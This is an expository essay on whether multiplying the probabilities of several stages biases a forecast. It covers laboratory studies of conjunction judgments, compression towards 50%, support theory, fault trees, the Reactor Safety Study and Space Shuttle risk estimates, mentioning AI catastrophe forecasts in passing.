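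More stages can also improve an estimate. If an event has a true probability of 1%, the same forecaster would put it at 17% when asked directly. The estimate falls to 2% if the event is split into four equally likely steps, and to 1.2% if it is split into six. Splitting an unlikely event corrects for compression until the individual steps reach 50%, after which further splitting makes the estimate too low. A long list is therefore evidence of bias only if many of its steps are close to certain.

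Catch-all entries for unforeseen problems have a similar effect. The first version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate had several categories of "other", which together gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons and so cut the final number to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Kaufman later removed most of this, after discussions persuaded him that his list of specific problems was nearly complete. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work, had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have done so if the estimate had reached it. His case shows that an estimate can have too many stages without its author acting in bad faith.

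### When the bias runs downward, upward or not at all

Success at one step can also make later steps less likely, and then too little conditioning makes the product too high. Suppose a box holds ten tickets, five of them winners, and someone draws five without putting any back. Each draw on its own has a 50% chance of producing a winner, so multiplying gives a 1 in 32 chance of five winners. But every winner drawn leaves fewer in the box, so the true chance is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6, or 1 in 252. A political campaign can work the same way if each early victory uses up money that the candidate needs later.

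Mathematicians call a strong form of this relationship negative association. Joag-Dev and Proschan apply it to draws without replacement in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*. *On Erdős-Ko-Rado for random hypergraphs I* (2014) states that when events are negatively associated, the probability that they all happen is at most the product of their separate probabilities. Ignoring this dependence therefore can't make a stepwise estimate too low.

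The direction of each error depends on facts about the case as well as on the forecaster's habits:

| Source of error | Too low | Too high | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little conditioning | The steps tend to occur together | The steps tend to exclude each other | The steps are independent |
| Mismatch between list and outcome | The steps are together sufficient, but not all necessary | The steps are all necessary, but not together sufficient | The steps are each necessary and together sufficient |
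| Compression | The true conditional probabilities are high | The true conditional probabilities are low | The true conditional probabilities are near the middle |

Each row describes a forecaster who makes no other mistake. When several errors occur together, their effects multiply, and they may partly cancel. In the candidate model, a forecaster who conditions perfectly but moves every answer a third of the way towards 50% gets 4.9%, below the true 7.7%. A forecaster who ignores conditioning reports 45.5% for each stage and gets 0.9%. If they also compress their answers in the same way, they report 47% for each stage and get 1.1%, so correcting only the compression would make their estimate worse.

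## What experiments show about judging multi-step events

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people usually overestimate how likely several things are to happen together. This finding does not refute Yudkowsky's charge that stepwise estimates come out too low, because most of the experiments asked people to judge the whole combination at once. In a stepwise estimate, people judge each step separately and combine the results by arithmetic. The same person can overestimate on one task and underestimate on the other.

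### Judging the whole combination

*Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1971) examines situations in which success depends on a correct choice at each of several more or less independent stages, such as choosing transport for each leg of a journey. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated conjunctions (the chance that all of several events happen) and underestimated disjunctions (the chance that at least one happens).

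Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, used a very simple task. Volunteers, mostly University of Oregon students, looked at pictures of three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. The table compares their average answers with the figures Fischhoff quotes from the two earlier studies.

| Chance of each of three events | True chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
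|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | – | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | – | – | 8% |

The error was worse for rarer combinations. Even with a small allowance for misjudging the size of a sector, 78% of the volunteers rated a combination as likelier than its least likely part at least once. It didn't help to give the probabilities as numbers, to offer an imaginary $100 prize or to describe the spinners as turning one after another. In a version that resembles a stepwise risk estimate, the three spinners stood for the chances that a landfill leaks, that the chemicals reach a person and that the person falls ill. About half of the people in that version mostly followed the rule that a combination can't be likelier than any of its parts, which was near the best result in any version.

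Other volunteers drew the spinners themselves. To give a player a 25% chance of winning, they typically coloured in about 40% of each of the three circles, which gives a 6.4% chance. Volunteers who looked at 12 single spinners underestimated a disjunction. They put the chance that at least one would stop on black at 67% on average, although their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%.

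Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Cohen and colleagues (1982) mention earlier experiments suggesting that many people add the chances at the different stages instead of multiplying them. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attributed the error to anchoring, in which people start from an available number and adjust it too little. If that number is the chance of a single step, it is too high for a conjunction and too low for a disjunction. People would then be too optimistic about plans that need many things to go right, and would underestimate the risk of failure in machines that break down when any one part fails. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but every strategy led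 to overestimation.

These findings weaken one common reason for thinking a stepwise estimate is too low. Suppose someone multiplies six probabilities and gets 2%, but after reading the whole story feels that it is about 20% likely. Given the experiments, we should expect such a gap even if all six numbers are right, so the feeling is poor evidence against the product. The findings don't show that stepwise estimates are too high, because multiplying avoids the mistake people make when they judge the whole story at once.

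### Judging the steps

In the spinner experiment, Fischhoff's volunteers judged single spinners quite accurately, except that they overestimated the smallest sectors. Multiplying their answers for the separate spinners would have produced much better estimates than the ones they gave for the combinations.

People can see the probability on a spinner, but in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), they had to learn the probabilities from experience. In the first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own mix of solid and striped marbles. After 40 draws from each box, the students estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing particular kinds from two boxes at once. They then watched 40 more draws from each box and answered again.

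The students' estimates for single boxes were on average only 3 or 4 percentage points too high, but they underestimated high chances and overestimated low ones. They put a 95% chance at about 83%, an 80% chance at 71%, a 50% chance at 53%, a 20% chance at 33% and a 5% chance at about a quarter. Their estimates for pairs of marbles were 17 or 18 points too high. More practice with the boxes made the single estimates more accurate but did not reduce the overestimation of pairs.

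For most of the students who answered consistently, a weighted average predicted the answers for pairs better than multiplication did. Nilsson and colleagues gave the less likely marble a weight of 80% and the likelier one 20%. Someone who thinks one marble has a 50% chance and the other 80% would put the pair at 56%, when the correct answer is 40%. An average can't be lower than the lowest probability in it, so anyone who combines probabilities this way will overestimate the chance that independent events all happen.

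The next table applies both methods to the students' average estimates for single boxes. The last two columns are calculations from those averages, not the students' own answers.

| Pair of marbles | True chance of both | Multiplying the estimates | Averaging the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with a 95% chance | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| One with 50%, one with 80% | 40% | 38% | 57% |
| Two with a 5% chance | 0.25% | 6% | 25% |

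Multiplying people's separate estimates gives a probability that is far too low when both marbles are likely to be drawn and far too high when both are unlikely. The criticism of stepwise estimates and the classic finding about conjunctions can therefore both be correct, because people underestimate likely steps when they judge them one at a time and overestimate unlikely combinations when they judge them as a whole.

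In a second experiment, with 41 students, Nilsson and colleagues let half of the participants see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. This cut the average overestimation from 20 points to 8, but averaging still described the judgments of half of that group better than multiplying did. By the last round, 8 of the 20 hardly ever rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts, while 6 did so more than 90% of the time. Writing down the steps evidently helps some people a lot and others not at all, which is a reason to do the multiplication on paper.

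Compression was also milder in this second experiment, where students saw 100 draws from each box in every round and estimated its probability right afterwards. One group estimated an 85% chance at 78%, and the other at 83%. Across these studies, people compressed least when they could see the probability and most when they had to recall it from a modest number of draws, and a forecaster judging whether an AI system will seek power has no record of draws to recall.

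### How one habit can produce both errors

*Cognitive uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) describes the same compression outside experiments with boxes of marbles, in how people value risky lotteries, draw inferences from data and predict future events.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a mechanism for it. In this model a person who judges an event calls a number of examples to mind, counts how many of them contain the event, and mixes the result with a starting assumption that favours neither answer. If the person draws N examples and the starting assumption has strength a, the average answer is

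reported probability = N/(N + 2a) × true probability + a/(N + 2a)

With four examples and a strength of 1, the answer is two-thirds of the true probability plus one-sixth. This moves every probability a third of the way towards 50%, as with the forecaster whose estimate of a 74% event fell to 26% when the event was split into six steps. With 18 examples, the person would move each probability only a tenth of the way. The model fits the finding that people compress probabilities less when they have more information.

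The person with four examples would also overestimate unlikely conjunctions when judging them as a whole. Three 50% events have a 12.5% chance of all happening, but this person would report 25%. For three 25% events, the chance is 1.6% and the person would report 18%. People in the spinner and gambling studies answered 30% to 34% for the 50% events and 11% to 15% for the 25% events, so this simple rule gives roughly the right size of error.

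Compression doesn't explain everything, because it keeps probabilities in order and so can't by itself make a combination seem likelier than one of its parts. The students in Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment made that mistake on about half of the trials. If random fluctuation in their answers caused it, the students whose answers varied most from one occasion to the next should have made it most often. The correlation was close to zero, so some people probably do average the probabilities of the parts.

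### Listing the ways an event could happen

An event can be divided into steps that must all happen or into different ways it could happen. Psychologists have also studied the second kind of division, which they call unpacking, and found that it tends to raise estimates of the event's probability.

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), explain why. According to their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is

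P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Suppose that "fire" has a support of 4 and "no fire" has a support of 6, so that a person puts the chance of a house fire at 40%. Mentioning an unattended stove, faulty wiring and a dropped cigarette brings evidence to mind that the single word did not, and might raise the support for a fire to 6. The judged probability is then 50%, although the event is the same. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the person thinks about smoke alarms, modern wiring and careful neighbours, the support for "no fire" may rise to 12, and the chance of a fire falls to 25%.

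In one of Tversky and Koehler's demonstrations, people assigned a higher total probability to death from natural causes when they judged cancer, heart disease and other natural causes separately than when they judged natural causes as a whole. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar pattern for medical diagnosis. The study presented three written cases, each with either a short list of possible diagnoses or a longer list that split up the category "other". The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it with both lists, and by more with the longer one.

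In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky revised support theory to separate two effects. Naming the ways an event could happen can raise its judged probability even when people give one number for the whole list. Asking for a number for each way and adding them can raise the total further. Compression alone would inflate the sum, because it raises every small probability. Suppose an event with a true chance of 30% can happen in three equally likely, mutually exclusive ways. Someone who moves every answer a third of the way towards 50% would put the whole event at 37% but each way at 23%, for a total of 70%. Under the sampling model, each additional way adds the same amount to the excess, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that experiments find a larger excess with longer lists.

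However, Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking an event into unusual examples can lower its judged probability. People asked how likely death is from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease may give a lower figure than people asked only about death from disease, apparently because the examples draw attention away from more common causes such as cancer. Someone who illustrates the danger from AI with a few exotic scenarios might therefore make it seem less likely, even though adding scenarios can only raise the true probability.

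Support theory suggests that how an author discusses each step can bias a stepwise estimate. An author who describes in detail how a step could fail unpacks the alternative to that step, and may lower the step's probability for that reason alone. Detail on how the step could succeed would have the reverse effect. A long report can do either at every step, so readers can't tell from its length which way the estimate is biased.

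Checking that a forecaster's probabilities for a step's success and failure add up to 100% also doesn't show that the forecaster has judged the step correctly. Support theory holds that judgements of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and experiments generally bear this out. Compression towards 50% preserves that sum. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of success to a step whose true chance is 95% will put its chance of failure at 20%.

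### The pull towards equal shares

People who have no estimate of their own can be led to one by the way a question is set out. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that when analysts ask people for the probabilities of a set of events, the answers lean towards equal probabilities. They suggest that people start by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence because the starting point depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

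Describing the same event differently can change how likely people think it is. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" can lead people to consider two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, and start from a probability of 1/2. "The hottest day of the week will be Sunday" can bring seven days to mind and lead them to start from 1/7. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, 73 people read an extract from a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% with the first type of wording and 23% with the second.

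In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online, after registering their methods and criteria for success. They found the effect again in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant, but it was weaker than in the original. One of the questions about near-total ignorance and a study in which people chose between bets gave no consistent support. Partition dependence seems to be real, but smaller and less reliable than the first results suggested.

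It bears on AI estimates because each step in a list is normally a yes-or-no question, with an equal share of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would therefore get 1.6% from six steps. The same person would answer 50% if asked directly whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and 12.5% if given a list of eight possible futures, one of them catastrophic. None of these three figures contains any information about AI. Critics who say that a stepwise format lowers the answer should therefore accept that a direct yes-or-no question about an unlikely event raises it.

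Conditional questions may be especially prone to this. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found evidence that people typically judge a conditional probability by dividing the possibilities into cases, removing those the condition rules out and counting the rest. Irrelevant information, small changes of wording and the grouping of cases all changed their answers. If forecasters treat a late step in the same way, they may remove the futures in which an earlier step failed, leaving two cases, success and failure. That would pull their estimates towards 50%, and they would also fail to consider what the earlier successes reveal about the world.

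### Whether breaking up a question makes answers more accurate

Estimates built from parts can be biased and still be better than direct ones. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher compared the two in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions with probabilities. They answered some directly. For others, they considered a related event and gave conditional probabilities, which the experimenters then combined. The combined estimates were more consistent than the direct ones when students repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate when scored by the squared distance between each probability and the truth.

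This experiment is the best evidence here for breaking up a question, but the students' method differs from a stepwise estimate. To find the probability of A using a related event B, people normally count both the cases where B happens and the cases where it fails, whereas a stepwise estimate leaves out the latter. The experiment supports thinking conditionally, but it does not show that multiplying a chain of six steps would work as well.

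The two calculations also treat random error differently. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a mathematical model, not an experiment, to derive the random error in a combined estimate from the characteristics of its parts. Suppose that B has a 50% chance, and that each number a person gives is typically 10 points too high or too low, independently of the others. If A has a 60% chance when B happens and a 20% chance when it doesn't, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8 points, compared with 10 for a direct estimate. If the two chances are 90% and 10%, the combined estimate is off by nearly 11 points, because an error about B now has a larger effect.

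In a product, by contrast, proportional errors accumulate. With six steps at 50% and the same 10-point error in each, the final number is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. That may be tolerable, since reporting 1% or 2.5% instead of 1.6% is a small mistake compared with the disagreements over AI. Random errors also push the product up about as often as down, so they can't explain why estimates would be consistently too low. That would require compression, poor conditioning or a faulty list.

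### What to expect from six steps

The table gives a rough prediction based on the average estimates from the marble experiment, Nilsson and colleagues' first. It assumes that a forecaster gives the same answer for each of six independent steps.

| True chance of each step | Average estimate of each step | True chance of all six | Product of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 74% | 33% |
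| 80% | 71% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.006% | 0.13% |

On these figures, multiplying a forecaster's estimates for each step gives about half the true probability if the steps are fairly likely, roughly the right answer if they are even bets, and about 20 times the true probability if they are unlikely. The error switches from too high to too low where each step has a true chance of a little under 60%. Laboratory experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's charge for outcomes whose steps really are likely.

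The prediction goes beyond the evidence in several ways. The participants were students judging marbles, whereas people who publish AI estimates have usually thought about the subject for months and may know about these biases. The draws were also independent, so nobody had to work out how one draw affected the chances of the next. Experiments on imagined evidence by Zhao and colleagues and by Aina and colleagues suggest that conditioning would add another error, which would lower the product if the steps share a cause. This error might be larger than the one from compression, but neither team asked participants to judge a chain of six steps.

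None of these experiments combined the features that matter most: a one-off event, several steps that depend on each other, and a comparison of the multiplied answer with a direct answer and the truth. Researchers could run such a test using questions that resolve within a year or so. They could randomly assign forecasters to give either a single probability or two, four or six conditional ones, then check whether events happened more often than the products implied. They would need hundreds of questions, since a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. The questions would also need to cover both likely and unlikely outcomes, because compression should push estimates for the two in opposite directions.

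## Fault trees and risk assessments of reactors and spacecraft

The laboratory studies never compared estimates for a long chain of dependent steps with actual outcomes, but engineers have had to. Since the 1970s, they have combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to calculate how often reactor cores will melt and spacecraft will break up. Enough accidents have happened since then to check those calculations.

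### How the trees work

A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. The analyst writes an event such as "no water reaches the reactor core" at the top, the events that could cause it beneath, then the causes of those events, and stops at failures with known rates, such as a valve sticking. Logical gates connect the levels. An AND gate means the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

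Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which could cool the core alone. A pump fails to start if its motor fails (4 times in 10,000), if its valve sticks (3 times in 10,000) or if a technician has left the pump switched off (3 times in 10,000). The OR gate adds these probabilities to get 1 in 1,000. The core goes without water only if both pumps fail, so the AND gate multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/1,000 to get one in a million.

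An event tree runs forwards from an initial failure, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it, so every path through the tree is a stepwise estimate. Suppose that pipes break once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), that both pumps then fail one time in a million (the figure from the fault tree), and that the containment building then leaks one time in ten. Radioactive material escapes along this path once in 10 billion reactor-years.

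A full probabilistic risk assessment has many such paths, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of those that end badly. It can include far more routes to disaster than a single chain, but only those that someone has thought of.

### When one cause disables several systems

The figure of one in a million assumes that the pumps fail independently. Engineers use the term common-cause failure, or common-mode failure, for a single fault that disables several components, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that also strike its twin. If each pump fails with probability Q, then

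P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at a tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The two pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as the independent calculation implies. The chain rule gives the same answer, because once the first pump has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is about 10%, not 0.1%. Adding a third identical pump leaves the risk at about 1 in 10,000 if shared faults disable all three, whereas the independent calculation gives 1 in a billion.

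In 1975 a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, explains that the electrical cables controlling the systems ran too close together. If each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, multiplying those chances would put the probability of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion. The paper also describes the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. In both cases the physical layout linked the failures, and a diagram of each system's function would probably not have shown this link.

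### A fault tree with branches missing

In 1978 the same three psychologists published an experiment on whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. They gave college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students divided 100 typical starting failures among the branches. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the six main branches. If these groups had noticed what was missing, they would have put all the failures from those branches under "all other problems". The table gives the average share that each group put there.

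| Group | Missing branches | Share with the full tree | Share expected with branches missing | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing failures to the last category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a follow-up study, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not fully adjust.

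A second experiment by the same team is more directly relevant to omitted routes. People who saw an incomplete tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. Both experiments compared these answers with those of people who saw the full tree, not with repair records, so the full tree may have led people to overestimate the danger. But a catch-all category clearly does not stop people from being influenced by which causes a tree shows.

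### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Before analysts had fault trees for whole reactors, they asked experts to estimate the risk of accidents. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission considered an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission used a poll of experts to put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

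The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its report number, WASH-1400, replaced the poll with fault trees and event trees. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff, directed the three-year, $3 million project. According to the subtitle of Bartel's history *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), it introduced risk assessment to the regulation of American reactors. The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a NASA-funded paper that compares risk assessments with later experience.

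The team had little data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors in 1975, concedes in a history that the executive summary still presented very low accident probabilities so confidently that it hid the uncertainty. Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis.

In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues were certain that the study's error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. They blamed a shortage of data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across the calculation. But they did not say that the central estimate was too low. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the reviewers commended the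 method and had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the narrow bands to the procedure the study's analysts used to set them, which had produced strong overconfidence in experiments. When people in those experiments gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Specialists did no better in a 1976 test, in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

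The nuclear industry's analysts defended the study's central estimate more strongly than Lewis did. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the study with operating experience, cites the Electric Power Research Institute's milder view that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

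The NRC (1979) issued a policy statement on the Lewis review on 18 January. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Core melts since 1975

Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents that melted a core at commercial reactors (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate predicted in the Reactor Safety Study. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

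Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. That is some evidence that the study's figure was too low, but it does not refute it. The record is much harder to reconcile with lower figures. If Science Applications' factor of 12 applied to core melts, the rate would be 1 in 240,000, and the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 26,000. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, that chance would be less than 1 in a billion.

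Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian statistics to make a more careful comparison and concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's risk assessments at a very high confidence level. He found that the result holds under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards have varied over time and between regions. He added that the industry's position in debates over legal liability suggests it has reached the same conclusion.

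That allowance for varying standards matters because a worldwide count includes very different reactors. The Reactor Safety Study covered American commercial plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a graphite core. The total also depends on what one counts. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, reports 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,300, and contrasts this with typical assessments of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. One can reach 11 by counting the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately and adding eight earlier cases. Five of those eight were in reactors cooled by gas or liquid sodium instead of water.

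Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, found no authoritative public record of accidents, so they reconstructed one from published sources. They used the International Nuclear Event Scale, on which the highest level, 7, is a major accident. From the historical record, they estimated a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world during a random five-year period, or about one every 33 years, and a 67% chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above. These figures aren't directly comparable to the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt rate because they count accidents by severity worldwide, not core melts per reactor.

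The causes of the three accidents are more informative than their number. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the core melted at Three Mile Island mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the Reactor Safety Study had left out when estimating how often emergency cooling would fail. Chernobyl began when operators took harmful actions of a type that risk analyses did not yet cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. On this reading, the study's estimates for the routes in its trees were fairly accurate, and most of the underestimate came from routes it had omitted. But this reading depends on classifying the accidents in hindsight, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

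In a later assessment of five American plants, the NRC noted that experience since the Reactor Safety Study had revealed failures of coolant pump seals, dependencies between systems and new common-mode failures. That experience had also revealed new ways to recover before a core melts, so correcting the study's fault trees did not always raise the estimate. The NRC still advised caution about any calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of the remaining uncertainties.

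### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, reported this disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He observed that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

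Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely. Managers again gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer gave 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre gave 1 in 300, and an independent consultant gave 1 or 2 in 100. The managers' two figures are inconsistent, because a Shuttle can also be lost through its boosters, fuel tank or heat shield, so the total risk had to be higher than the risk from the engines alone.

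Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission takes about 500 seconds of engine time, so that is at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine, not counting known but unsolved problems. Solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that great care might bring their failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

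The managers' figure does not seem to have come from a fault tree. Feynman quotes a NASA document that described the probability of success for a crewed vehicle as "necessarily very close to 1.0" and contrasted numerical probabilities with "engineering judgment". The Shuttle is therefore a poor example of people being misled by multiplying probabilities. A rough calculation from past rocket failures would have given NASA a far better estimate than its managers' intuition did.

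Officials also misread the success of earlier flights. On those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a warning. A forecaster who treats each completed step as evidence about the next can make the same mistake by ignoring how the step succeeded.

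NASA later calculated how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied a model built on 30 years of experience to the shuttle as it was at each stage of the programme. The calculated risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, which ended with the loss of *Challenger*, but by the end of the programme it had fallen by almost a factor of ten. Benjamin and colleagues give this work's estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported NASA's results in 2011 as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

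NASA completed its first 24 Shuttle flights without a loss, which had only a 7% chance of happening at those odds. Either NASA was lucky or the hindsight figures are somewhat too high. An overestimate would not be surprising, since the analysts knew which parts had later failed. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' original estimate.

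A risk assessment at the time would not have found all of this danger. Benjamin and colleagues took the hindsight model and removed what NASA had learned from the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and of *Columbia* in 2003. They concluded that the true risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown then. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have shown 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

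The same comparison gives widely varying results for uncrewed rockets. The early risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in great haste, was about ten times the risk from known problems. For the American Atlas, it was three times. For Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, the two risks did not detectably differ. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system, ranging from about the size of that risk for a cautious design built without much time pressure to nine times that size for a new technology developed in a rush. They would add no margin after about 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off.

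### Forecasts without failure data

Someone forecasting a one-off event can omit routes to it as easily as an engineer can, but has no record of past accidents from which to estimate a margin. The engineers' margin would not work either, because multiplying by five is sensible for a risk of 1 in 50 but turns a 30% chance into 150%.

Omissions can also bias the estimate in a different direction. Engineers who overlook ways for a rocket to fail will overestimate its chance of success. In a stepwise estimate of a catastrophe, the catastrophe happens if every step does, so an author who overlooks obstacles to a step will overestimate the probability of catastrophe, while one who omits other routes to catastrophe will underestimate it.

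Shared causes also matter for one-off forecasts, but they cannot cause errors as large when the steps are fairly likely. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands, learning that its twin has failed can raise its failure probability by a factor of up to 1,000. If a step has a 50% probability, learning that an earlier step happened can at most double it. Ignoring a shared cause can therefore make the combined probability of two such steps too low by a factor of at most 2, and that of six steps by a factor of at most 32.

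The engineering record provides little evidence about compression, the drift of probability estimates towards 50%. An analyst who has a count of how often a valve sticks does not need to rely on intuition, so there is little room for drift. Where engineers had no counts and relied on judgement, as with the Reactor Safety Study's error bands, the better-documented fault was overconfidence.

A forecaster without failure data also faces a shared cause of failure that testing would remove. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both pumps come from a faulty batch and each fail once in 20 demands, and that otherwise each fails once in 2,000. Either pump still fails about once in 1,000 demands, but both fail together about once in 40,000, which is 25 times the rate if their failures were independent. A few hundred trial runs would usually reveal a bad batch. Nobody can run those trials for an event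 that will happen once or not at all, so a forecaster who may be wrong about how the world works has to allow for the same possible error at every step.

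## How stepwise forecasts have compared with outcomes

When Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, his two examples were Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination and Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics. Kaufman replied that two examples were too few to tell whether the method helps or hurts in general, and asked for other cases in which it had succeeded or failed. In a note below Yudkowsky's post, he said he wanted to see such cases before anyone called the method "a fallacy or a reasoning trap". Only Silver's forecast can be compared with an outcome, since nobody yet knows whether cryonics works.

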